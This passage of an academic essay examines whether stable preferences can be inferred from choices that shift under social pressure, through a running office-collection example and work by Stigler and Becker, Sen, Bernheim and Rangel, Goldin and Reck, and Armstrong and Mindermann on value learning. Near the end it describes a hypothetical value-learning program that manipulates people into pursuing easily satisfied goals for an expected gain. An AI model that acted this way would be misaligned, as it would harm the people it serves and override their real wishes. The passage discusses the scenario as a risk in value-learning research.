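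Some of the other evidence is also shaky. Doris emphasized a 1972 experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin. In it, 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with one of 25 who hadn't found one. When other researchers repeated the experiment two years later, the dime made no clear difference.

The strongest support for Doris comes from older research that did follow the same people. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to lie, cheat and steal. A child who was honest in one test was only slightly more likely to be honest in another, with an average correlation of a little over 0.2. This is evidence that honesty is less general than most people think. But Epstein's arithmetic applies here too. If single tests correlate at 0.2, the averages of two separate sets of ten tests would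 correlate at about 0.71. The children may also not have seen the tests as the same kind of thing. A boy who would never take a coin might think that looking up an answer is fair if everyone else does it, in which case he would be following a different rule from the one the experimenters had in mind.

Rachana Kamtekar objects to the first step, arguing that Harman and Doris treat a virtue as a habit of producing one kind of behaviour, whereas traditional virtue ethics understood it as a way of reasoning well about everything at stake. A good person who has to weigh a stranger's need against a promise to someone else won't always help the stranger. This objection fits the seminarians, who had been told that somebody was waiting for them. It is less convincing for cases where people had no important competing concern.

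Christian Miller takes a middle position; he thinks most people have stable and fairly broad traits that are neither virtues nor vices. Someone might be strongly disposed to help when they feel guilty and just as strongly disposed not to when they fear embarrassment. They would look inconsistent to anyone counting their good deeds, even though their dispositions had stayed the same. Miller's view seems closest to the evidence, though it is hard to see much practical difference between his mixed traits, Doris's local ones and the patterns that Mischel and Shoda described. On all three accounts, people have lasting characteristics that help to predict what they will do.

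Doris's own advice depends on what a person values. He imagines someone whose flirtatious colleague invites them to dinner while their spouse is away. Doris thinks this person should decline rather than go and trust in their good character once the wine is open, because it is much easier to choose the right situation in advance than to resist the wrong one. That may well be good advice, but only someone who values being faithful has a reason to take it, and anyone who takes it has acted on that value in choosing where to spend the evening.

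## When behaviour changes, have the preferences changed?

Suppose Erna tells a friend that she won't give anything towards her manager's leaving present, because the manager was unkind to junior staff. The next morning three colleagues stop at her desk with an envelope, and she puts in £20. Social pressure clearly had something to do with it, but at least five explanations fit what she did:

1. *Price*: Erna has always cared what her colleagues think. With three of them watching, refusing would have cost her goodwill that she values at more than £20.
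2. *Belief*: She noticed that junior staff had given money too, and concluded that the manager can't have been so bad. This is informational influence, as when one of Asch's participants decided that his eyes had deceived him.
3. *Lapse*: She wanted to refuse even if it annoyed her colleagues, but she got flustered and reached for her purse.
4. *Preference*: She now wants to give. Either the visit changed what she wanted, or she had no settled wish until someone held out an envelope and she had to form one.
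5. *Part*: She was playing the good colleague because the occasion called for one, much as some of the Stanford guards said they had been acting.

Two hypothetical situations show how the explanations differ. In the first, the office holds another collection for the same manager the next day, with an anonymous box in an empty room. In the second, the same three colleagues ask her again over a drink, as friends rather than organisers. The table shows the most likely result of each situation under each explanation, and whether she would take back her £20 if she could.

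| Explanation | Gives to the anonymous box? | Gives over a drink? | Takes the £20 back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | No | Yes | Only if nobody will know |
| Belief | Yes | Yes | Only if she learns she was wrong |
| Lapse | No | Perhaps, if flustered again | Yes, even if colleagues find out |
| Preference changed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Preference formed on the spot | Could go either way | Could go either way | Could go either way |
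| Part | No | No | Yes, once the part is over |

More than one explanation can also apply. Someone may at first only pretend to want something and later come to want it, and the three colleagues may each have given for a different reason.

### How fixed preferences produce unstable behaviour

On the price explanation nothing about Erna changes, yet her behaviour can still swing a long way. A small model makes this easier to see. Let the chance that someone complies be

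1 / (1 + exp(−(*p*·*s* − *v*)))

Here *v* is how strongly the person objects to the act, *s* is the pressure, *p* is how sensitive the person is to pressure, and exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. When the push from other people, *p*·*s*, equals *v*, the chance is 50 per cent. The chance rises with pressure and falls with the strength of the objection, but it never reaches 0 or 100 per cent, because moods and accidents always leave some doubt.

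For example, person A might have a mild objection (*v* = 1) and some sensitivity to pressure (*p* = 2), while person B objects much more strongly (*v* = 3) but is also more sensitive (*p* = 4). Only the pressure changes, and these numbers stay the same.

| Pressure (*s*) | A complies | B complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 95% | 99% |

An observer who saw A and B only at a pressure of 1 would think they had the same values. With no pressure, though, A complies more than five times as often as B. At a pressure of 2, B complies slightly more often than A, so an observer who saw them only at that pressure might conclude that B was less opposed to complying.

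Milgram's participants look rather like B. In his standard version, 62.5 per cent went to 450 volts, compared with 2.5 per cent when there were no orders. If all the participants had been alike, which they weren't, those figures would correspond to an objection of about 3.7 and a sensitivity of about 4.2. The calculation shows that widespread obedience is compatible with a strong and unchanging objection to hurting people.

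A changed preference would still affect A's behaviour after the social pressure ended, but the pressure itself would not. If giving way had lowered A's objection from 1 to 0, A would then comply half the time with nobody watching, compared with 27 per cent before.

### Tastes like the Rocky Mountains

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They argued that when people start to behave differently, an economist should keep searching for a change in prices or incomes. They wanted to explain nearly all behaviour this way, and used "price" broadly to include the time, effort and skill it takes to get what one wants.

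Someone who listens to a lot of good music, for example, often comes to want more of it. Stigler and Becker explain this by saying that the listener has become better at appreciating music, so each hour of listening now yields more, whereas most people would say that the listener's taste has changed. The two explanations differ in substance, because Stigler and Becker's implies that young people should put extra time into music as an investment, since they have more years left to use the skill.

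They treated conformity in a similar way. People want social distinction, which is the sum of what their social surroundings provide and what their own efforts add. When other people buy the new fashion, those who don't lose standing and have to spend more to recover it. They conform although their tastes haven't changed. Likewise, if half of Erna's office gives nothing, her refusal will hardly stand out, but if everyone else gives £20, it will.

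Stigler and Becker expected fashions to concentrate on things that are visible and don't last long. That would explain why there are fashions in clothes but not in car pistons, and why furniture goes out of fashion more than houses do. These predictions could have turned out wrong, so the fixed-tastes view has some empirical content.

The explanation loses that content when nobody measures the price separately from the behaviour. If Erna gives, we can say that her colleagues' goodwill must have been worth more than £20 to her, and if she refuses, that it must have been worth less, so nothing she did could count against the explanation. Stigler and Becker came close to admitting this. They called their hypothesis "trivial" in the sense that it merely tells economists to apply their usual logic as widely as possible, accepted that nobody could prove it directly, and asked readers to judge it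 by its usefulness. Sugden (1991) raises a similar problem about economists who define rationality as consistency alone. Any theory of choice has to assume some consistent pattern, so their definition makes "rational-choice theory" a tautology.

Researchers can avoid circular reasoning by setting the price of resisting social pressure before they look at the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The door-to-door charity study near Chicago partly did this by offering people cash to complete surveys.

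Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes hardly differ between people is also much stronger than the price explanation requires. A and B can have fixed preferences and still be very different from each other. Stigler and Becker would presumably attribute the difference to what the two had learned or practised. But whether it is called "skill" or "taste", the difference still matters to anyone who wants to know what A and B value. Stigler and Becker said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

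### What a choice reveals

Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists rely on revealed preferences, because they couldn't observe people's feelings. Amartya Sen objected in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). He argued that the method depends on an "assumption of revelation", and that people can act "as if they are maximizing a different welfare function" from their own.

One of Sen's examples was the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither betrays than if both do. If both stay silent, each may badly want to go home but refuse to betray a partner. An observer who infers preferences from choices will instead conclude that each was happy to risk a longer sentence.

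Sen later distinguished two ways other people can matter to a choice. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, explains that in *sympathy* another person's welfare affects one's own, while in *commitment* one acts for a reason that may go against one's own welfare. Erna might put the same £20 in the envelope because it would pain her to see the manager leave with nothing, or because she once promised to contribute to every collection.

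Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, works out how much an observer can still infer when each person has two rankings of the options, one from their own interests and feelings and one from principle. If someone chooses to give, we know only that the two rankings didn't both favour keeping the money. Silva-Leander assumes that at least one ranking favoured giving and that, without further information, each is equally likely to have done so. The chance that the person wanted to give for their own sake is then at least 50 per cent.

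Silva-Leander also assumes that the people in a crowd have independent motives. If so, when ten people give, the chance that none of them wanted to for their own sake is at most one in 1,024. But social pressure can make this assumption false. The same three colleagues visited all ten desks, so pressure from them could account for every donation.

Some later defenders of Samuelson's approach think that Sen's objections are harmless, a reply that Hédoin assesses in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*. The objections would be harmless if "preference" meant only a pattern in someone's choices, but then we couldn't infer what the person values from their preferences. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, gives the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. It is trivially true that he would rather riot than not, but it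 doesn't follow that he wants a new government, since he may only think it dangerous not to join.

Osmani also recounts Sen's example of the last apple, which is much like Erna's case at dinner. She seems inconsistent if her options are described as "apple" and "nothing", but not if they are described as "the last apple, in front of other guests" and "an apple from a full basket". Osmani concludes that a reversal of choice needn't be a reversal of preference. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from changing choices alone that people have no stable preferences. But if options are described in enough detail, no two occasions offer the same one, and nobody can be inconsistent. We should add only details that we have independent reason to think the person cares about, as most dinner guests care about looking greedy.

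### Preferences made to order

All of this assumes there is a preference behind the choice. In their edited book *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic raise the possibility that people often have to build one on the spot from whatever cues are available. Slovic's earlier article of the same title describes the experiments behind this view, including one that he and Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino.

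Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. In a typical pair, the safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance in 12 of losing 24. The riskier bet gave two chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and ten chances in 12 of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and gamblers chose each about equally often. Later, the researchers asked each gambler for the lowest price they would accept for each bet. The riskier bet got the higher price about 88 per cent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the riskier one.

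People setting a price seem to start from the largest prize and adjust downwards, usually not far enough, whereas people choosing between bets pay more attention to the chance of winning. They may therefore choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit this finding and listed 13 possible objections, one of which was that psychologists had run the experiments and might have made participants behave oddly. They designed a study to address these objections, but the reversals remained. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

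The form of the question can matter even more. In a study of road safety, 67 per cent of people chose a programme that saved more lives over one that saved fewer but cost less per life. Other people saw the same two programmes with one number missing, and filled it in so that the programmes were equally attractive. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

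These results are hard to reconcile with the price explanation, because nobody was applying social pressure. If rewording a question can reverse an answer, removing the pressure won't necessarily reveal an existing preference ranking.

Slovic limits this account to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgery or damage to the environment. It therefore fits the famous pressure experiments quite well, since few people had ever thought about shocking a stranger or guarding a mock prison. It also fits Turchin's concern with unusual decisions better than it fits his example of apples and oranges. But people who form a preference on the spot draw on what they already care about. The gamblers wanted throughout to win money and not lose it, and struggled only to combine the two aims. Similarly, hardly any of Milgram's participants went to 450 volts when they were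 free to choose the shock level, which suggests that most of them already objected to causing severe pain.

### Knowing what is appropriate

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, give a more social version of this view in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They argue that communities create a sense of what is appropriate, and that this sense guides much of what people do. People act one way with friends, another with family and another at the office. On this account, an individual's preferences are largely a product of social life, so a theory has to explain them rather than take them as given.

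Leibo and colleagues model a decision as completing a pattern. The brain takes in the situation so far and produces a likely next step, roughly as a language model produces the next word. On this view, Erna put money in the envelope because that is what people in her office do when one comes round, not because she weighed £20 against goodwill. She might not be able to say why she did it. Leibo and colleagues give the example of how close to stand to someone in conversation, a standard that people follow and enforce without being able to state it.

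This would make the setting more important than the audience. If giving is what people do at work, Erna may well give to the anonymous box there too, but she might not give to the same envelope at her tennis club. But secrecy alone made a great difference in the dictator game, where students stopped paying to leave once the stranger could never learn of their choice. Leibo and colleagues could answer that different conduct is appropriate in secret. That may be true, but standards of conduct, like prices, can explain any behaviour unless someone says in advance which standard applies where.

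Following the philosopher Richard Rorty, they don't claim to describe how humans "really are". They want readers to judge the theory by its usefulness, as Stigler and Becker wanted theirs judged. In their view, societies hold together through ways of settling conflict, even though their members want different things. They therefore think it is a mistake to look for one hidden objective that everybody shares, and would rather have AI systems learn what is appropriate in each context.

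### Paintings and quiz questions

Taste and social influence are hard to measure separately because people tend to spend time with others who share their tastes. If two friends like the same painter, either could have influenced the other, or they could have become friends because they both liked that kind of art. Dvorak and Fischbacher (2024), in *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences*, avoided this problem by measuring people's tastes first and then showing them what strangers had chosen.

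In one experiment, 174 students in Konstanz chose between pairs of paintings and between pairs of answers to quiz questions. Each student first made 50 choices of each kind alone, then ten after seeing what five others had picked. Those five had chosen without seeing anyone's answers. The students had a reason to choose paintings honestly, since each later received a postcard of one they had picked.

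A student asked about the same pair twice might repeat the earlier answer just to be consistent, so Dvorak and Fischbacher never did this. They predicted the preference between two paintings from how the student had compared each of them with two others. If someone mildly prefers a Monet to a Klimt and strongly prefers the Klimt to a Picasso, we can guess how they would compare the Monet with the Picasso.

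Their statistical model closely resembles the one for A and B. It adds a term for private taste to a term for how popular the student expects each option to be. Both terms mattered in both tasks, but taste counted for more with paintings and popularity for more with the quiz. The average estimates imply that a student who has no view of their own and expects three quarters of the others to pick a certain option would pick it about 79 per cent of the time if it were a painting and about 95 per cent if it were a quiz answer. The difference makes sense, because other people's answers are evidence about a fact but not about what one would like on a postcard.

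Some students also knew that an evaluator would see their choice alongside those of the other five and pick one of the six people to lose €10. This threat made students follow the others more when choosing paintings, while the chance of being picked to gain €10 made them follow less. Neither changed how much they followed the others on the quiz, perhaps because they were already copying one another for information.

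The painting result is what we would expect if pressure changes the consequences of a choice but leaves preferences alone. The threat gave students more to lose by standing out, and they stood out less. Dvorak and Fischbacher also tested whether the threat and the reward had changed how much weight students gave to their own taste. Allowing for such a change didn't improve the model's predictions, so the simplest reading is that taste kept its influence while the pressure changed. However, they didn't ask students about the paintings again afterwards, so they couldn't have detected a change in taste that came after a student went along with the group.

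The study also provides evidence on whether preferences play a small role. Dvorak and Fischbacher compared their full model with simpler ones, using a score on which lower numbers mean better predictions of new choices. The full model scored 3,157. Leaving out social influence raised the score to 3,652, and leaving out private taste raised it to 4,192, so removing taste worsened the predictions about twice as much as removing influence. The choices were harmless and the pressure was mild, so we can't assume the same for Milgram's experiments.

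Leibo and colleagues describe standards of conduct as often arbitrary. Dvorak and Fischbacher reach a different conclusion by simulating each of the experiment's 120 choices over 100 rounds, with people seeing some of one another's decisions after each round. The majority usually settled on the option that people had initially preferred on average, so a group's behaviour is some evidence of what its members like. But the simulations assume that private tastes stay fixed while people influence one another. Anyone who thinks tastes are socially made would reject that assumption, and the experiment was too short to test it.

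### Telling the explanations apart

Private choice is the most useful single test, but it can mislead. After giving £20 in front of colleagues, Erna might also give to the anonymous box just to avoid feeling inconsistent, which would make it look as if her preference had changed. Dvorak and Fischbacher's method of asking about related choices instead of the same one would help here too.

The timing of the private choice also matters. Simon (2008) studied how people's preferences shift while they are making up their minds, without social pressure. The shifts had disappeared a week later, and within 15 minutes in a second experiment. If preferences formed under pressure fade as quickly, a researcher who waits a week will find that Erna's original preference has returned and may wrongly conclude that she never wanted to give.

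A better test would offer Erna two private choices, one within a few minutes and another after a week. If she stops giving as soon as she is alone, the price, lapse and part explanations all remain possible. If she gives at first but not a week later, she probably formed a preference just for that occasion. If she gives both times, either her beliefs or her preference changed. To find out which, the researcher can tell her that the junior staff gave only because someone pressured them. If she then stops giving, the change was probably in her beliefs.

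If someone pays to avoid social pressure, that is good evidence that the pressure makes their preference harder to act on without changing it. Erna can refuse the envelope for free, so if she pays £5 to be out of the office when it comes round, she must expect refusing to be unpleasant. The students who gave up a dollar to leave the dictator game seem to have felt the same. Not paying is weaker evidence against this explanation, because people often don't see pressure coming and may give way to pressure they wouldn't have paid to avoid.

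The remaining test is regret, which could separate a lapse from a payment Erna thought worthwhile. Asking her whether she regrets giving the £20 isn't reliable, because she told her friend she wouldn't give and so has reason to sound sorry. A researcher could instead offer to return the money on condition that her colleagues hear about it. She should refuse if she gave to keep their goodwill, and accept if she was only flustered.

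Even then, someone has to decide which of her choices was the mistake. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* warns that when people's choices vary with context for reasons that seem irrelevant to their interests, it isn't obvious which choice is correct, if any. Perhaps Erna was mean when she took the money back, and the visit to her desk had brought out her better side. One way to decide is to use Sen's idea of a ranking of preferences, in which people ask which preferences they would like to have. Erna may wish she were more generous, or less afraid of her colleagues. If she wishes she were less afraid, the £20 was a lapse by her own standards.

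## Can stable values be inferred from choices that shift with pressure?

Someone could learn a good deal about Erna from an anonymous box or an offer to return the £20, but only if they can set up these situations for her. Economists and programs that learn what people want often have to work from choices people have already made. When those choices differ between public and private, it isn't obvious that anyone can infer a value from them.

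### From consistent choices to a ranking

Revealed-preference theory recovers a person's ranking of options by comparing their choices from different menus. It relies on a consistency rule, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Someone who picks an apple when a pear is available shouldn't, on another occasion, pick a pear when an apple is available. If a person's choices from every menu of two or three options obey this rule, exactly one ranking fits those choices. An observer can then read that ranking from the choices between pairs and predict what the person would take from a longer menu.

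An example with invented figures can show how inferring stable values from choices fails when social pressure varies. Erna's office collects for leaving presents several times a year, and the organisers usually offer staff a choice of two amounts. A coin toss decides whether three colleagues wait at a person's desk for the money or the person puts it in an anonymous box in an empty room.

| The two options | Erna, watched | Erna, alone | Staff choosing the larger amount, watched | Staff choosing the larger amount, alone |
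|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 or £5 | £20 | £5 | 70% | 20% |
| £5 or nothing | £5 | £5 | 90% | 60% |
| £20 or nothing | £20 | nothing | 80% | 30% |

When the organisers offer all three options at once, Erna gives £20 if watched and £5 if alone.

Erna's choices are consistent within each setting. In public she ranks £20 above £5 and £5 above nothing, while in private she ranks £5 first, nothing second and £20 last. An observer who combines the two sets would conclude that she prefers £20 to nothing and also nothing to £20. Describing the options in more detail would remove this conflict, as it did with the last apple, but the observer could then infer nothing about her public choices from her private ones.

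### Keeping what no situation reverses

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose keeping only the rankings that hold in every situation. They write *x P\* y* when a person never chooses *y* if *x* is available. In Erna's case, this leaves one comparison. She never gives nothing when she could give £5, so £5 ranks above nothing. Her choices between £20 and £5 conflict, as do her choices between £20 and nothing, so the method doesn't rank either pair.

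When every menu appears in every situation, as it does here, the method amounts to treating Erna when watched and Erna when alone as two people and keeping only the preferences they share. Someone giving on her behalf would know to give £5 rather than nothing, but would not know whether to give £20 instead.

The surviving comparisons can never form a cycle, however erratic the person is. If *a* ranked above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*, a person offered all three could choose none of them, because each would be ruled out by one of the others. Since people do choose something, such a cycle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any ranking with finer distinctions would sometimes contradict a choice the person made.

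The drawback of this caution is that each new situation can remove comparisons but never add any. Bernheim and Rangel admit that if a theory covered every conceivable situation, conflicts might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide". Suppose a man would never give a 450-volt shock unprompted, but gives one when Milgram's experimenter insists. His choices conflict, so the method can't rank stopping above continuing, even if he begs to stop. This seems far too cautious, and it gives Turchin's argument some support, because strong enough pressure can remove almost any ranking if an observer refuses to discount any choice.

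Bernheim and Rangel do allow an observer to discard choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking the wrong way, which doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. The same rule might exclude the Stanford prisoners' choice to go quietly back to their cells, if they believed they couldn't quit. It wouldn't exclude Erna's £20, because she knows she can refuse.

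The observer also has to decide whether an audience is part of what Erna chooses or part of the circumstances of her choice. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether the feature would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of what is chosen. If an assistant filled Erna's envelope, her colleagues could hardly blame her for the amount, so their scrutiny seems to be part of the circumstances. But if they are cold towards her for the next month, their scrutiny looks more like part of what she chose. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw this line in different places.

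They also define welfare by choice itself and treat preferences as a convenient tool for predicting choices, without claiming to uncover what a person really wants. An assistant can therefore use their method to decide what to do without overruling Erna, but concluding that she values giving £5 takes another step.

### Learning from the people who don't shift

In most real data, each person chooses only once, so nobody can see whether a given individual would have acted differently in other circumstances. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn something from such data anyway. They designed their method for features like which option is the default, and it needs four assumptions. Applied to the office, these are:

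1. Being watched doesn't change which option a person prefers.
2. Who is watched has nothing to do with what they would choose, which the coin toss guarantees.
3. Anyone who would choose the same way whether watched or alone prefers what they choose.
4. Being watched never makes anybody give less.

When staff can give £20 or nothing, 30 per cent give £20 alone. By the fourth assumption, these people would also give if watched. Another 20 per cent give nothing even when watched, so they would give nothing alone. Together, 50 per cent of staff choose steadily, and the share of them who prefer to give is

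0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 60%.

The other half of the staff give only when watched, and we cannot infer what they prefer from the four assumptions. The share of the office that prefers giving £20 is therefore somewhere between 30 per cent, if everyone in this half really wants to keep their money, and 80 per cent, if everyone in it really wants to give. For the choice between £5 and nothing, the same reasoning gives a range of 60 to 90 per cent, so a majority must prefer to give £5. As with Erna, we can determine the preference about the small gift but not the large one.

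These limits depend heavily on the fourth assumption, that nobody reacts against pressure, but the earlier experiment on littering found that some people do. Without that assumption, the share who prefer giving £20 could be anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent. Goldin and Reck point out that a majority could even choose one option in each situation while a majority prefers the other.

The 60 per cent applies to the whole office only if people who yield to pressure have the same tastes as people who don't. But when Goldin and Reck studied a company pension plan, they found that employees who went along with the default, whether it was to join or stay out, were more likely than the others to want to join. To account for such differences, researchers can compare people who yield with people of the same age or income, for instance, who don't. They can also make some people more susceptible by having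 them memorise a ten-digit number while they decide. If the distraction doesn't affect what people want, the extra choices it changes reveal something about the people it makes susceptible.

For social pressure, the first assumption is probably the hardest to accept. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. Neither choice is a mistake, because the weather changes what the person wants. If Erna gives £20 to keep her colleagues' goodwill, the audience has likewise changed what she wants, and the method doesn't apply. It applies if she was only flustered. An analyst therefore has to know why people give way before using the method, and the record of choices doesn't show why.

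The third assumption can also fail. Staff who suspect that the organisers can trace gifts in the anonymous box may give steadily because they feel watched both times.

### Must there be a true preference underneath?

Goldin and Reck assume that even the people who shift have a preference, which their choices don't reveal. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to this way of thinking, which they find throughout behavioural economics. They argue that it treats people as perfectly rational choosers trapped inside a psychological shell that causes their mistakes. The economist's job is then to work out what the inner chooser would have done. But nobody has explained the psychology of this inner chooser, and such a chooser may not exist.

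In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and typically valued the mug at $3.12. Others received a mug first and then said what they would sell it for, typically $7.12. It is hard to see why owning a mug for a few minutes should more than double its value, so something seems irrational, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

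Infante and his colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, we can safely say the customer wanted to pay less. That judgement is easy because we can rank the bills by price without asking the customer. We have no such independent ranking for mugs, or for how much to give to a departing manager.

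Critics call this approach *preference purification*, but it has defenders. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that economists can do without the inner chooser if they understand rationality as structural, meaning roughly that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than as following the right procedure. On this view, Erna's purified preference could be the one she would have if her attitudes were coherent, and it needn't already exist inside her. This avoids the odd psychology, but Erna could become coherent by giving less in public or by giving more in private, and something other than coherence has to decide between them.

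The objection is much weaker against conclusions about people whose choices don't shift. Goldin and Reck note that anyone who thinks inconsistent people have no relevant preferences can use just the 60 per cent figure and ignore everybody else. The objection also mostly doesn't apply to Bernheim and Rangel, because they never relied on a hidden preference.

### What behaviour alone can't settle

Value learning needs more than a safe partial ranking, because a program that acts for people in new situations has to know what they were trying to achieve, including when they failed. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a program could work this out from behaviour. This is a question of **identification**, meaning whether any amount of behavioural data could single out one explanation.

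Armstrong and Mindermann divide an explanation of a person into two parts. The reward function *R*, which inverse reinforcement learning searches for, represents what the person wants. A *planner* *p* turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, habits, biases and weaknesses. The behaviour itself is a policy *π*, a complete list of what the person does in every circumstance, including under threats and manipulation. An explanation fits if

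*p*(*R*) = *π*.

Even if the program already knows *π* perfectly, so that more observation couldn't help, every possible reward function fits. This is because for any reward function *R*, there is a planner that ignores *R* and produces *π*.

That planner is absurd, but more natural explanations can fit the same behaviour. Erna gives £20 when watched and nothing when alone. The middle columns of the table below show what giving is worth to her overall, compared with giving nothing.

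| Explanation | Worth of giving, watched | Worth of giving, alone | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants approval | +£10 | −£20 | Correctly both times |
| She wants to refuse but yields | −£20 | −£20 | Wrongly when watched |
| She wants to give but something holds her back alone | +£10 | +£10 | Wrongly when alone |

In the last case, she may be generous but forget about the collection unless somebody is standing there. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in both situations, but they imply opposite ways to help her. She needs protection from her colleagues if she wants to refuse, and a reminder if she wants to give.

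Scientists usually deal with competing explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found that it favours the wrong ones. Three very short explanations are always available:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing.
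- The person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

Each of these three explanations is only a line or two longer than a description of the behaviour. No explanation that fits can be much shorter than that description, because anyone who has the explanation can work out the behaviour from it. So all three are about as simple as possible.

A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, people who have just thought of a high number will often pay more for things, and a full account would have to explain why this seems to affect chocolate more than wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that every sensible account is longer, but they prove that any account has a mirror image of about the same length, in which all the person's wants are reversed and the planner reverses them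 again. A program therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Erna loves approval or hates it.

The proofs require a reasonable programming language, since someone could make the true explanation the shortest by inventing a language with the answer built in. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either.

The result matters because a mistaken program could do great harm. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever plan the program adopts, the plan's loss under some reward function will be at least half the worst loss that any plan could cause.

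Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a program that can put people under pressure. Most of us would say that someone manipulated into an action doesn't really want it. But a program might assign a one per cent probability to the idea that people truly want whatever they pursue under manipulation. It could then manipulate them into pursuing something extremely easy to provide. One per cent of an enormous gain could outweigh a probable small loss, so the program would calculate a net expected benefit to people from manipulating them. A milder case already occurs when a recommendation system shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the products.

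### How people manage it anyway

One reply is that people infer one another's wants all the time. If a man pulls at a locked door, swears and starts searching his pockets, almost anyone would guess that he wants to get in. Observers tend to agree about such cases, and the person being watched would usually agree with them.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that their theorem also applies to human observers. If people can infer values when behaviour and simplicity aren't enough, they must be relying on other beliefs too. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs *normative assumptions*, which cover what people are likely to want and what counts as behaving sensibly. Observers agree because they share the assumptions, and they rarely notice them because everybody they know shares them too.

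It seems right that human wants can't be inferred from behaviour alone, but they don't have to be if we can state the necessary assumptions and build them in. These assumptions vary, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same conduct in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choices between gambles are rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument.

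People can also share a wrong assumption. The psychiatrists and students who predicted what Milgram's participants would do agreed with one another and badly underestimated obedience. Most of them presumably assumed that a person who doesn't want to hurt anyone will stop when the victim asks. An observer who believes this and sees a man press the last switch will conclude that he didn't mind hurting people. Assumptions that work well in cases like the locked door can therefore mislead us about behaviour under strong and unfamiliar pressure, and Turchin's argument applies to those cases.

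The theorem also doesn't show that people have no values. If the evidence in a burglary fits three suspects equally well, the police can't name the burglar, but somebody still broke in. Evidence other than behaviour may help identify a person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confident manner, that he holds the better hand. If we could see how her brain made the decision, we could tell whether she used the cards or his manner. But with a real person, we would first have to work out which parts of the brain represent the cards, which raises a similar problem of interpretation.

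### Models that include error

Several researchers have built assumptions about human weakness into their programs. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) starts from the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program that treats mistakes as random noise will infer from the daily smoking that this person wants to smoke.

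Their program models people who may have false beliefs or give in to temptation. It multiplies the value of a delayed reward by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *d* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Under this formula, someone can prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but switch to the $100 when the 30th day arrives. The program covers both people who foresee their own weakness and people who don't.

In a simple simulated town, one walker sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in for a doughnut. Another takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program can explain both walks by the same preference for the café, because only the second walker expected to be tempted. People who correctly forecast their response to pressure differ from those who don't in much the same way.

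Evans and colleagues then gave the program three walks by one person, who ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour. A standard program would infer that this person prefers doughnuts. Theirs put the probability that the person prefers the café at 59 per cent, because a detour is hard to explain unless the person was avoiding something. When 50 people judged the same walks, 54 per cent said the person preferred the café.

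The agreement is encouraging, but both figures are close to an even split, and the test can show only that the program's assumptions about temptation match people's. Evans and colleagues recognised this and called for ways to evaluate such programs without relying on human guesses. A programmer could replace the doughnut shop with three colleagues holding an envelope. The program would then classify Erna's £20 as a lapse if the programmer had listed yielding to colleagues as a weakness, but as a success if the programmer had listed approval as something people want.

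A more recent model deals with several motives at once. *Inferring Hidden Motives* explains that someone might choose a particular division of money out of generosity, guilt, a wish to come out ahead or indifference. The usual dictator game makes these motives harder to tell apart because the total is fixed. Every dollar given away both helps the other person and narrows the gap between the two players, so nobody can tell which of these the giver cared about.

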